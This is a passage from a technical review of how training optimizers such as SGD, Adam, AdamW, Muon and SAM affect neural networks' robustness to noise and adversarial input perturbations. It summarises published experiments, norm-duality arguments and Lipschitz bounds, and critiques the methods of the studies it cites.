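Researchers first doubted adaptive methods because of their standard accuracy. Wilson and colleagues argued in 2017 that these methods often do worse than SGD on new data, and constructed a regression problem in which the failure is extreme. Khoury analyzed how robust the SGD and adaptive solutions to that problem are.

The first feature of each example equals its label, +1 or −1, and the next two features are always 1. Each example also has private features that are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Positive examples, which are more common, have one private feature each, and negative examples have five.

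Starting from zero, an adaptive method gives every feature that looks useful a weight of magnitude 1/4. The weights are positive for the first three features and take the sign of the example's label for the private ones. The training scores then match the labels exactly, with (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 for a positive example and (−1 + 1 + 1 − 5)/4 = −1 for a negative one. But a new example's private features have zero weight, so its score is (y + 2)/4. This is positive for either label, so the adaptive solution labels every new example +1. Gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which relies mostly on the first feature and labels every new example correctly.

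Khoury writes that one might have expected the adaptive solution to resist ℓ∞ attacks, because it has a small ℓ∞ norm, and finds that it resists them very poorly. The dual norm removes the surprise. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, the distance formula gives these distances from a new positive example to the boundary:

| | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
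| Adaptive methods | 0.011 | 0.18 | **3** |
| Gradient descent | **0.26** | **1.01** | 1.03 |

(Khoury's published formula gives 0.20 instead of 0.18 for the adaptive ℓ2 distance, apparently because of an algebra error.) The adaptive solution is about three times as robust to ℓ1 attacks but far less robust to the other two. Its ℓ1 robustness is of little use because the solution misclassifies every new negative example.

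### Seven datasets and three kinds of perturbation

Standard accuracy differed much less between optimizers in a larger comparison on real images. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained convolutional networks with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets. They tried a wide range of learning rates for each optimizer and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy on unperturbed images. They trained for 200 passes through the data, with no weight decay and no augmentation except random flips, and averaged the results over three runs.

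They then tested each network on images with random Gaussian noise and on images altered by a strong set of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three of the datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). The ℓ∞ attacks have size 2/255 on all three. For the datasets in the order listed, the noise variance is 0.007, 0.005 and 0.05, and the ℓ2 attacks have size 0.2, 0.2 and 1.

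| Dataset | Optimizer | Standard | Noise | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 90.2 | **68.7** | **37.6** | **21.3** |
| | Adam | **90.7** | 58.5 | 29.6 | 13.9 |
| | RMSProp | 90.5 | 61.5 | 25.5 | 14.0 |
| SVHN | SGD | 96.1 | **93.8** | **63.6** | **49.8** |
| | Adam | **96.5** | 91.5 | 57.8 | 47.5 |
| | RMSProp | 96.4 | 91.9 | 57.9 | 46.3 |
| Imagenette | SGD | 89.4 | **67.2** | **44.1** | **14.3** |
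| | Adam | **89.8** | 29.1 | 31.5 | 6.2 |
| | RMSProp | **89.8** | 28.3 | 30.3 | 6.2 |

SGD had the lowest standard accuracy on six of the seven datasets, usually by about a point or less. The largest gap was on Caltech101, a set of 101 object categories, where RMSProp reached 73.8% and SGD 70.8%. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255, however, RMSProp's accuracy on that dataset fell to 1.9% and SGD's to 27.9%.

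The few exceptions to SGD's lead in robustness occur under the weakest perturbations, where differences in standard accuracy still matter. Even with this lead, SGD-trained networks are not robust by the usual measure. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255, half the common benchmark size, reduces the SGD network's accuracy to 0.9%.

Ma and colleagues left out batch normalization, a layer that rescales the network's internal values, because it can affect robustness. When they added it, SGD was still more robust in most tests. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ attack of size 1/255, SGD kept 48.6% accuracy, while the other two kept 37.7%.

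Their Vision Transformer results are weaker evidence about optimizers, because every run used the same frozen features, which left little room for the networks to differ. They took a transformer that someone else had trained with Adam, froze everything except its final classifier, and trained that part on Imagenette for ten passes. Standard accuracy was 99.2% with SGD and 99.9% with Adam and RMSProp. Under noise with a variance of 0.1, accuracy was 91.3% with SGD and 88.6% with Adam. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, it was between 5% and 6.2% with all three.

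The same pattern appeared in a network that recognizes spoken words. SGD, Adam and RMSProp had standard accuracies of 85.1%, 85.5% and 84.7%, which fell to 70.0%, 60.7% and 59.6% under a small ℓ2 attack. All three optimizers started with a learning rate of 0.1 in this test, whereas Adam's rates for the image datasets were between 0.0002 and 0.0005. The audio result may therefore reflect Adam's unusually high learning rate.

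### Frequencies the network doesn't need

To explain the gap, Ma and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies.

They first removed either the high-frequency or the weakest patterns from the training images, then tested networks trained on them on unmodified images. Accuracy remained high even when they removed more than half the patterns. Training on the full images therefore doesn't determine how a network should respond to those patterns, much as separable data don't determine a linear classifier's weights.

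The second test added random noise to one of ten equal-sized frequency bands at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by a similar amount for all three optimizers. As the noise moved to higher bands, its effect on networks trained with SGD quickly faded, while those trained with Adam and RMSProp could still lose a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were especially vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper-middle bands.

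If Adam's networks were simply more sensitive to everything, noise in the lowest frequency band should have hurt them more too, but the results there were similar. The difference seems to lie mainly in the patterns that the training task doesn't constrain, though the test doesn't show why an adaptive optimizer would give those patterns more influence.

### Three pixels and sign descent

A regression problem with three-pixel images illustrates a possible mechanism. Any such image is a weighted sum of a flat pattern (1, 1, 1), a slope (1, 0, −1) and a zigzag (1, −2, 1). Suppose no training image contains the zigzag. The zigzag part of the weights then has no effect on the training loss. The gradient is a combination of training images, so it contains no zigzag either, and gradient descent leaves that part of the weights at its starting value.

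Sign descent can change the zigzag part of the weights. For example, the gradient (3, 1, −1) has no zigzag component, because 3 − 2·1 − 1 = 0. Its signs are (1, 1, −1), and 1 − 2·1 − 1 = −2, so the sign descent step does have one. Once the flat and slope parts of the weights are right, nothing in the loss removes the zigzag that has built up.

For inputs like these, which have more energy in the flat pattern than in the slope, Ma and colleagues prove that if the weights start near zero, gradient descent ends up more robust to ℓ2 attacks than sign descent. In their numerical example, their measure of vulnerability, the expected squared error under attack, was 14.6% higher for sign descent, so an ℓ2 attack could move the prediction about 7% further. Adam followed a similar path to sign descent. However, gradient descent keeps whatever random zigzag was in the starting weights. With many unused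 patterns, this can add up to a large vulnerability, which starting from zero would avoid.

This example also permits a check against duality. Converting the final weights back into pixels gives about (10.0, 2.9, −4.2) for gradient descent and (8.2, 6.4, −5.9) for sign descent. The most that an attack of size 1 can change the prediction is the dual norm of these weights:

| | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
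| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | **17.0** | **11.2** | 10.0 |
| Sign descent | 20.5 | 12.0 | **8.2** |

Sign descent does worse under the two attacks that Ma and colleagues used on their networks, but better under the ℓ1 attack, which they didn't use. The zigzag makes the weights more equal in size, which lowers the largest weight but raises the sum of their sizes. Using irrelevant frequencies also defends the model against an attacker who can change only a few pixels.

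### Lipschitz bounds

A neural network has no single weight vector whose norm one could compare. Ma and colleagues instead used the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, but the product of the layers' individual constants is an upper bound. They calculated this bound for all seven datasets:

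| | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | **3.80** | 5.75 | 6.21 |
| FashionMNIST | **3.83** | 8.12 | 5.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | **26.81** | 28.70 | 37.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | **40.41** | 41.87 | 41.71 |
| SVHN | **22.65** | 30.45 | 28.31 |
| Caltech101 | **18.53** | 26.20 | 45.84 |
| Imagenette | **23.99** | 28.55 | 27.11 |

SGD has the smallest bound every time, which fits its greater robustness. But the size of the difference in the bound is a poor guide to the size of the difference in robustness. On CIFAR-100 the three bounds are within 4% of one another, yet SGD's accuracy averaged over the three kinds of perturbation was 55.7%, against 45.3% for Adam and 47.6% for RMSProp. (These figures count a prediction as right if the correct class is among the five highest scores.)

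A Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the output. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the bound without changing any prediction. Resistance to an attack depends on the gap between the class scores divided by how quickly that gap can shrink. The networks trained with Adam might have larger bounds partly because their scores are larger, and the table doesn't rule this out.

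### An ℓ1 attack would separate the explanations

For a linear classifier, Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks both move the score in proportion to ‖w‖₂, the norm that gradient descent keeps small, so SGD should do better under both. ℓ∞ attacks move the score in proportion to ‖w‖₁. Neither optimizer specifically minimizes this norm, but it is often smaller for gradient descent's weights than for sign descent's, as in the three-pixel example. The results on seven datasets agree with these predictions.

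These results are also consistent with the simpler idea that Adam produces more sensitive networks in general. The two explanations differ on ℓ1 attacks, where the linear theory predicts that Adam is more robust because idealized Adam approaches a large margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm. Neither Khoury nor Ma and colleagues ran such attacks on their networks. If Adam's networks turned out to be more robust to ℓ1 attacks, the case for duality would be much stronger, although small batches and many layers weaken the link between Adam and the ℓ∞ weight norm. Duality would be a poor explanation of the gap if they were less robust to these attacks as well.

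Other differences between the training runs, most obviously the learning rate, could also account for some of the gap. Ma and colleagues chose the learning rate for standard accuracy, while Khoury chose it for robustness and found that no optimizer was consistently best without adversarial training. Adaptive methods may have settings that are nearly as accurate and much more robust, but that a search for accuracy alone would miss. Plotting standard and robust accuracy at every learning rate would test this.

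Ma and colleagues' test of momentum gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. They added momentum of 0.9 to SGD without changing the learning rate, which in PyTorch makes steps about ten times longer when the gradient is steady. On Imagenette under an ℓ∞ attack of size 1/255, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 56.4%. Replacing SGD with Adam lowered it to 39.4%, a slightly smaller change. On the other four datasets in this test, momentum made only a small difference, sometimes for the worse, so longer steps don't reliably help.

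Turning off weight decay removed one possible cause of the difference but made the runs less like ordinary training. Since a small ℓ2 penalty can override an optimizer's implicit bias in a linear model, the gap between SGD and Adam might be smaller with the usual amount of decay.

As with the small networks in the previous section, different optimizers may not make equal progress in the same training time. Comparing networks at the same training loss would help separate the direction an optimizer favours from how far training has progressed.

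### Muon on corrupted images and text

The newest comparison, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds Muon and uses larger datasets. The researchers trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and a small Vision Transformer (ViT-S). They also trained two language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (354 million). They tuned each optimizer's learning rate on clean validation data. In the image experiments, "Adam" means AdamW.

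They tested the image classifiers on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. For the language models, they inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped characters in ordinary text to imitate typing errors. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual next word or word fragment.

| Model and measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
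| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | **32.2%** |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | **55.8%** |
| GPT-2, perplexity on corrupted text | 39.7 | not tested | **37.9** |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on corrupted text | 33.6 | not tested | **31.9** |

Muon comes first in every row. Its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is only 0.3 points, and SGD is slightly better on blurred images and on digital distortions such as compression. The GPT-2 Medium figures come from a single run, while the others are averages of three runs.

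SGD does better than Adam on the convolutional image classifier, as it did under noise in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, but Adam does better by almost five points on the transformer image classifier. These results therefore don't support a general rule that SGD gives more robust networks, at least for this kind of corruption.

Every model is tested on the same blurred photographs and misspelled sentences, so these corruptions are not worst-case attacks. A model can perform well on ImageNet-C and still have almost no adversarial robustness. The Vision Transformer that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned with SGD kept 91% accuracy under heavy noise but only 1.3% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 1/255.

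A classifier that is more accurate in general will also tend to be more accurate on corrupted images. The accuracies in the table don't separate this effect from resistance to corruption. To do that, one would compare how much accuracy each model loses from clean to corrupted images. Ruan and colleagues also tested the models' features on unperturbed images. They froze the image networks and trained a new linear classifier on top for each of four other datasets. Muon had the highest accuracy in all eight cases, for example 86.0% on a set of flower photographs with ViT-S, compared with 84.6% for Adam and 84.7% for SGD. Part of Muon's lead on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect better features in general.

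### A larger margin without a larger distance

Ruan and colleagues attribute Muon's robustness to larger margins. By "margin" they mean the raw gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, with no weight norm dividing it. At the last layer of ViT-S the average gap was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. (The main text says that they measured these gaps on corrupted images, but the appendix says clean ones.)

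They also prove a theorem about a simplified problem with m groups of n classes, the way dog breeds form one group among animals. Each class has one input, with value a in a coordinate shared by its group and value b in a coordinate of its own, where 0 < a ≤ b. A linear classifier starts from zero and trains with infinitesimal steps and no momentum, so Adam becomes exactly sign descent.

Two numbers then describe all the scores: u separates classes within a group and v separates the groups. The correct class leads the others in its group by u and classes in other groups by ((n − 1)u + v)/n. The ratio v/u stays fixed throughout training for two of the optimizers:

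$$\text{Muon: }\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \text{Adam: }1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

Both ratios exceed 1, so the smallest lead, which is the margin, is u. An optimizer with a higher ratio relies more on telling groups apart to lower the loss, so it reaches a given loss with a smaller u. Muon therefore has a larger margin than Adam at any given training loss. By the theorem, which assumes that m and n are large, Muon also has a larger margin than gradient descent unless the loss is extremely small.

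For 100 groups of 100 classes with a = b = 1, the ratios are about 10 and 101. When the training loss reaches 0.1, the margin is 10.5 for Muon and 6.9 for Adam. The proof guarantees Muon's lead over gradient descent until the loss falls to about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, which is far lower than ordinary training reaches.

To see what these margins mean for an attacker, we can calculate the distances to the boundary from the weights in the proof. For two classes, the distance is the gap between their scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weights. Within a group, Adam's weights for two classes differ by 2t in one coordinate and −2t in another after training time t, and the gap is 2t. The ℓ2 distance is therefore 2t/(2√2 t), or 0.71. For Muon the differences are t and −t and the gap is t, which gives 0.71 again. The same calculation for every pair of classes gives the distance to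 the nearest boundary:

| | Margin at a loss of 0.1 | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | **10.5** | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Adam | 6.9 | **0.50** | 0.71 | 1 |

Muon's larger margin gives it no advantage under ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, and under ℓ∞ attacks its boundary is closer than Adam's. The wider gap between its scores comes with larger differences between the weights, which let a perturbation close the gap faster. Muon may still resist blur and typing errors better for other reasons, but this theorem doesn't imply the same for adversarial attacks.

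## Adversarially trained deep networks: SGD, AdamW and Muon compared

Networks trained without attacks keep almost no accuracy at the usual attack sizes, so changing the optimizer often shifts their robust accuracy by only a few points. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to around 50%, which makes differences between optimizers easier to see. It also makes optimization harder, because each gradient is computed on images that an attack has just altered to exploit the current weights.

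### How SGD became the default

Almost all early work on adversarial training used SGD with momentum. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared it with other optimizers by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. The paper measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Optimizer | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
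| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD with momentum | 82.5% | **48.5%** |
| Adam | **83.2%** | 44.0% |
| AdamW | 81.7% | 42.4% |

In experiments by Pang and colleagues, Adam matched SGD on unperturbed images but was 4.5 points less accurate under attack. However, they ran Adam and AdamW at a single learning rate, 0.0001, while their SGD settings came from earlier work on adversarial training. They also found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, more than the gap between SGD and AdamW.

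Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* that SGD with momentum is poorly suited to adversarial training. When they trained ResNet-18 against attacks of size 8/255, the average length of an example's gradient was 10.0, compared with 4.3 in ordinary training, and the variance was higher too. SGD's steps are proportional to the gradient, so a few examples with very large gradients can dominate a batch.

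As a remedy, they shortened any example's gradient that exceeded a set length before averaging the batch. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, averaged over three runs, while standard accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.4%. The method also nearly eliminated robust overfitting. With ordinary SGD, accuracy under a weaker attack fell from a peak of 50.9% to 44.2% by the end of training, but with the new method it fell only from 53.0% to 52.8%. Computing a separate gradient for every example made each update about 8.5 times slower, although a faster approximation kept about half the gain.

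Even rescaling each batch's gradient to a fixed length, without treating examples separately, raised robust accuracy to 47.8%. This changes the step's length but not its direction, so the optimizer's norm is still ℓ2. A difference of about one percentage point between two optimizers may therefore have nothing to do with their norms.

### Five architectures and ImageNet

Yan, Huang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. They trained three convolutional networks and two Vision Transformers, with 11 to 303 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. Three training settings each used one type of attack, of size 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 or 12 in ℓ1. In the fourth, joint training, they randomly chose an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attack for each batch. They tested every network against each of the three attacks, and also measured the share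 of images on which it withstood all three (the union).

The table gives standard accuracy, then ℓ∞ robust accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The results are from the best checkpoint, the saved copy of the network that was most robust on a small validation set.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.60 / **45.81** | 65.18 / 39.64 | 78.04 / 43.86 |
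| WRN-34-10 | 80.02 / 44.11 | 69.92 / 42.47 | 83.16 / **46.71** |
| WRN-34-20 | 75.98 / 41.12 | 73.37 / 42.59 | 82.13 / **46.58** |
| ViT-B | 64.65 / **30.97** | 17.93 / 12.12 | 60.66 / 30.36 |
| ViT-L | 70.15 / **34.26** | 16.98 / 12.85 | 60.42 / 31.79 |

Muon has the highest standard and robust accuracy on the two wide convolutional networks (WRN). SGD leads on the small convolutional network and on both transformers, though its robust lead on ViT-B is only 0.6 points. After joint training, the same optimizer leads on each network in union accuracy, but Muon's lead on WRN-34-10 shrinks to 0.15 points.

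The transformers trained with AdamW barely beat the 10% accuracy of random guessing. Their standard accuracy is also below 18%, so the models failed to train at all, and these runs give little information about which attacks AdamW's solutions resist. For ViT-L, Yan and colleagues tried to stabilize AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00005 and stronger weight decay, but training still failed. AdamW is a common choice for training transformers on ordinary images, so other settings might well have worked.

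SGD also came first on ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on joint ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. Standard and ℓ∞ robust accuracy were 56.0% and 22.2% for SGD, 48.4% and 19.0% for Muon, and 42.4% and 7.6% for AdamW. SGD could use an initial learning rate of 1.0, but the other two needed 0.0001. The researchers suspect Muon needs more tuning at this scale and don't treat the result as final.

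Muon's clearest advantage was speed. On PreActResNet-18, it reached a union accuracy of 40% to 44% within 10 to 15 passes, when SGD was still at 25% to 35%. By the end of training, the two had about the same union accuracy.

Robust overfitting still occurred with Muon, and on the transformers it was worse than with SGD. On ViT-B, ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell from 30.4% at the best checkpoint to 19.9% at the last with Muon, and from 31.0% to 26.2% with SGD. On WRN-34-10, the drop was smaller with Muon (2.9 points) than with SGD (6.9 points). The largest drop was with Muon on WRN-34-20 after joint training, where ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%.

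### Tuning, checkpoints and attack strength

On the wide networks, Muon beats an unusually weak SGD baseline. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with SGD against the same ℓ∞ attack and reached 86.1% standard accuracy and 52.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Yan and colleagues' robust accuracy was 8 points lower with SGD and 5.5 points lower with Muon. With Pang and colleagues' settings, WRN-34-10 was also more robust than the smaller ResNet-18, as one would expect, whereas in the table above SGD gets worse as the convolutional networks grow.

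The learning rate may be the cause. Yan and colleagues started their convolutional networks at 1.0, ten times the value that Pang and colleagues used. None of the 21 earlier adversarial training methods that Pang and colleagues list started above 0.3. Yan and colleagues report no search over learning rates for any optimizer on CIFAR-10. They also give no separate value for AdamW on the convolutional networks. If it also started at 1.0, that would be 10,000 times the AdamW rate in Pang and colleagues' test.

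Most runs used a weight decay of 0.0005, but the effect of that value depends on the optimizer. For example, *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that weight decay and an ℓ2 penalty differ under Adam. On the transformers, the learning rate started at 0.001 and fell in two stages, so its sum over roughly 39,000 steps was about 14.5. Multiplying that sum by 0.0005 shows that decay shrank Muon's weights by only about 0.7% over the whole run.

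Checkpoint selection distorts some of the other results. Yan and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness, even for networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. For SGD on WRN-34-10 after ℓ1 training, they therefore selected a network with 47.6% standard accuracy and 33.3% ℓ1 accuracy, although the final network had 83.9% and 51.0%. Comparing optimizers at the selected checkpoint would greatly understate SGD's final robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

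They report neither repeated runs with different seeds nor error bars. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about half a point for each accuracy near 50%, so leads of 0.15 or 0.6 points mean little. Variation between training runs would add to that error.

The attacks look reasonably strong. The main one, APGD, is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. On WRN-34-10, it gave lower accuracies than a 100-step attack with a fixed step size, and the three optimizers rank in the same order under both attacks. But for all three optimizers, the AutoAttack accuracies that Yan and colleagues list for this network match their APGD accuracies to two decimal places. AutoAttack includes other attacks besides APGD and would normally fool at least a few more images, so one set of numbers is probably mislabelled. There is also an error in the results for the final SGD-trained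 ViT-B after ℓ∞ training, because its listed union accuracy of 27.7% can't be higher than its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack alone, which is listed as 26.2%.

Yan and colleagues also attacked the wide networks with images designed to fool a different network. Muon usually did best, but the results add little information beyond standard accuracy. For WRN-34-10 after ℓ∞ training, such an attack lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for Muon, 3.6 for SGD and 3.3 for AdamW, so the networks with higher standard accuracy stayed ahead.

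### Does AdamW do relatively better against ℓ1 attacks?

The linear theory pairs AdamW with ℓ1 attacks, and these results allow a test of that pairing, which was missing for networks under ordinary training. Because AdamW was usually less robust than SGD overall, the test is whether its deficit shrinks or becomes a lead when the attack changes from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. The table shows AdamW's robust accuracy minus SGD's at the best checkpoint, in percentage points. It excludes the transformers, which AdamW failed to train.

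| Network | Attack in training | Difference under ℓ∞ attack | Difference under ℓ1 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreActResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | −6.2 | +2.0 |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ∞ | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| WRN-34-20 | ℓ∞ | +1.5 | −5.8 |
| PreActResNet-18 | ℓ2 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ2 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| WRN-34-20 | ℓ2 | −1.6 | −3.1 |

If duality carried over, the values in the last column would be higher than those in the column before it. They are higher for PreActResNet-18 but lower for both wide networks. Training against ℓ1 attacks doesn't favour AdamW either. At the final checkpoint, AdamW's ℓ1 accuracy was 49–50% across the three networks, while SGD's was 51–54%.

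The test is weak evidence against duality, because its conditions are far from those of the theorems. In the theorems, an optimizer's norm selects among classifiers that withstand the attack on every training image, but these networks probably still fail on many training images at the best checkpoint. The untuned settings could also hide a modest effect. Still, choosing AdamW to defend one of these networks against ℓ1 attacks would usually have given worse results than choosing SGD.

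The training attack and the architecture had a much larger effect on ℓ1 robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that adversarial training seems to work well at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. The robustness it produces often fails to carry over to other kinds. For SGD on WRN-34-10, changing the training attack from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 raised final ℓ1 accuracy from 5.7% to 51.0%. After ℓ∞ training with SGD, ViT-B kept 32.6% accuracy under ℓ1 attack at its best checkpoint, compared with 8.0% for WRN-34-10.

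### The spectral-norm ceiling

Muon with weight decay λ limits each layer's spectral norm to 1/λ, and Yan and colleagues start their explanation of Muon's robustness from this limit. At their weight decay the limit is 2,000, or about 2,200 allowing for Muon's approximate orthogonalization.

They then multiply the layers' limits to bound the whole network, much as Ma and colleagues did with Lipschitz constants. If layer ℓ has spectral norm at most B_ℓ, an attack of ℓp size ε cannot change the label when the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score exceeds

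$$\sqrt2\;c_p\,\varepsilon\,\prod_\ell B_\ell ,$$

where c_p is 1 for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and √d for ℓ∞ attacks on images with d pixel values. For a plain network with only three layers and every B_ℓ equal to 2,000, the gap would have to exceed 5.7 billion to guarantee resistance to an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5. The formula therefore certifies nothing in practice. Yan and colleagues agree that it isn't a usable certificate and present the ceiling as a guarantee of stability during training.

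Even for that purpose, it is very loose. The largest spectral norms they measured in any layer ranged from about 1 to 55. On the transformers, the learning rates give a much tighter limit. They add up to about 14.5, so Muon with exact orthogonalization cannot raise a layer's spectral norm by more than that, with or without weight decay.

The measured norms don't explain the ranking of the optimizers either. AdamW had the smallest spectral norms on PreActResNet-18, where it was the least robust under ℓ∞ attack, and the largest on WRN-34-10 and ViT-B. SGD often had the smallest norms even though it has no such bound. Yan and colleagues contrast Muon with AdamW, whose norms they say grow without bound. But AdamW's weight decay limits every weight to Xie and Li's bound of 1/λ, which implies a finite bound on the spectral norm, though one much larger than Muon's.

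A second proposed explanation is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. On PreActResNet-18, the average over layers stayed near 5 for Muon and was similar for SGD, but rose to about 50 for AdamW within 30 passes over the training data. Yan and colleagues suggest that a low condition number helps gradients pass evenly through the network. This could help explain AdamW's difficulties in training, but a correlation across three optimizers on one network can't establish it. Also, a small singular value doesn't make a layer easier to attack, because perturbations in the corresponding direction barely change the layer's output.

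Their last theorem concerns speed. Ignoring momentum and approximation errors, a Muon step of size η lowers the loss by about η‖G‖\*, where ‖G‖\* is the nuclear norm of the gradient matrix G. Yan and colleagues argue that this makes Muon's progress per step larger than SGD's. The comparison depends on how one measures a step. If G has r non-zero singular values, Muon's step has Euclidean length η√r. A gradient descent step of the same length would lower the loss by about

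$$\eta\sqrt r\,\|G\|_F\;\ge\;\eta\,\|G\|_* ,$$

where ‖G‖_F is the Euclidean length of G. Each optimizer makes the most progress when its own norm measures the step. The theorem fits Muon's fast start, but it describes the training loss and gives no reason to expect higher robust accuracy on new images.

### Enforcing smaller norms

A product of spectral norms can be a useful bound if training keeps the norms small enough. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared ways to do this when training with Muon and AdamW. Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, while their own "spectral soft cap" mainly shrinks the singular values near or above a chosen limit. The soft cap suits Muon because each Muon step can change the spectral norm by at most a known amount, so the cap can be made just strong enough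 to cancel that change. They prove that the limit then holds throughout training, but offer no such guarantee for AdamW.

In a comparison of 1,600 small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW at a given bound on the network's sensitivity, with either weight decay or spectral normalization. The choice of optimizer does seem to make a difference here, since the comparison covers many settings and applies the same constraints to both optimizers.

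Newhouse and colleagues chose two networks with about 45% standard accuracy each and tested them under ℓ2 attacks. One used Muon with the soft cap and had a sensitivity bound of 15.2. The other used AdamW with ordinary weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. Neither network trained on attacked images. As the attacks grew stronger, the Muon network lost accuracy more gradually, and it stayed more accurate under the larger attacks. Because the networks differed in both optimizer and constraint, this test can't separate Muon's effect from the constraint's.

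These bounds are small enough to compare with actual scores. Newhouse and colleagues divide the length of each vector by the square root of its dimension. For 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the bounds in ordinary Euclidean lengths are 0.87 and 435. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, guaranteeing resistance to an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 requires a score gap of about 0.6 for the first network and 307 for the second. A gap of 0.6 is attainable, but the first network's standard accuracy of 45% is low for CIFAR-10.

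Depth makes the problem much harder because the layers' bounds multiply. Doubling the permitted norm in each of 50 layers multiplies the overall bound by about 10¹⁵. Newhouse and colleagues trained a language model with 145 million parameters and an overall bound of 10. It predicted the next token (a word or word fragment) correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. They had to raise the bound to 10²⁶⁴ to match the unconstrained model's accuracy. The largest internal value they observed in the model with the higher bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one, so its actual behaviour was probably far from the worst case the bound allows.

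### Perturbing the weights as well

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Yan and colleagues combined SAM with adversarial training, using ρ = 0.05, and compared it with Muon. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at the best and last checkpoints.

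| Network and test | SAM, best | SAM, last | Muon, best | Muon, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-34-10, ℓ∞ training, ℓ∞ attack | 46.1 | **46.2** | **46.7** | 43.8 |
| WRN-34-10, joint training, union | **40.6** | **40.5** | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| ViT-B, ℓ∞ training, ℓ∞ attack | 28.1 | **28.5** | **30.4** | 19.9 |
| ViT-B, joint training, union | **28.0** | **29.0** | 27.0 | 19.2 |

Muon leads at the best checkpoint after ℓ∞ training, but SAM leads in every row by the end of training because its accuracy hardly falls. SAM computes an extra gradient at each step, which normally doubles the computation. Adversarial training already computes about ten gradients per step for the attack, so in one timed run on WRN-34-10 SAM took only 12% longer than Muon. Dabouei and colleagues report that adding a related method, which also perturbs the weights, to a variant of adversarial training with SGD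 raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.9% to 50.1%.

A short calculation shows why resisting changes to the weights can help against changes to the input. Suppose the first layer multiplies an image x by a matrix W. An attack δ changes the layer's output by Wδ. The same change results from leaving the image alone and adding to W the matrix

$$E=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|_2^2},\qquad\text{because } Ex=W\delta .$$

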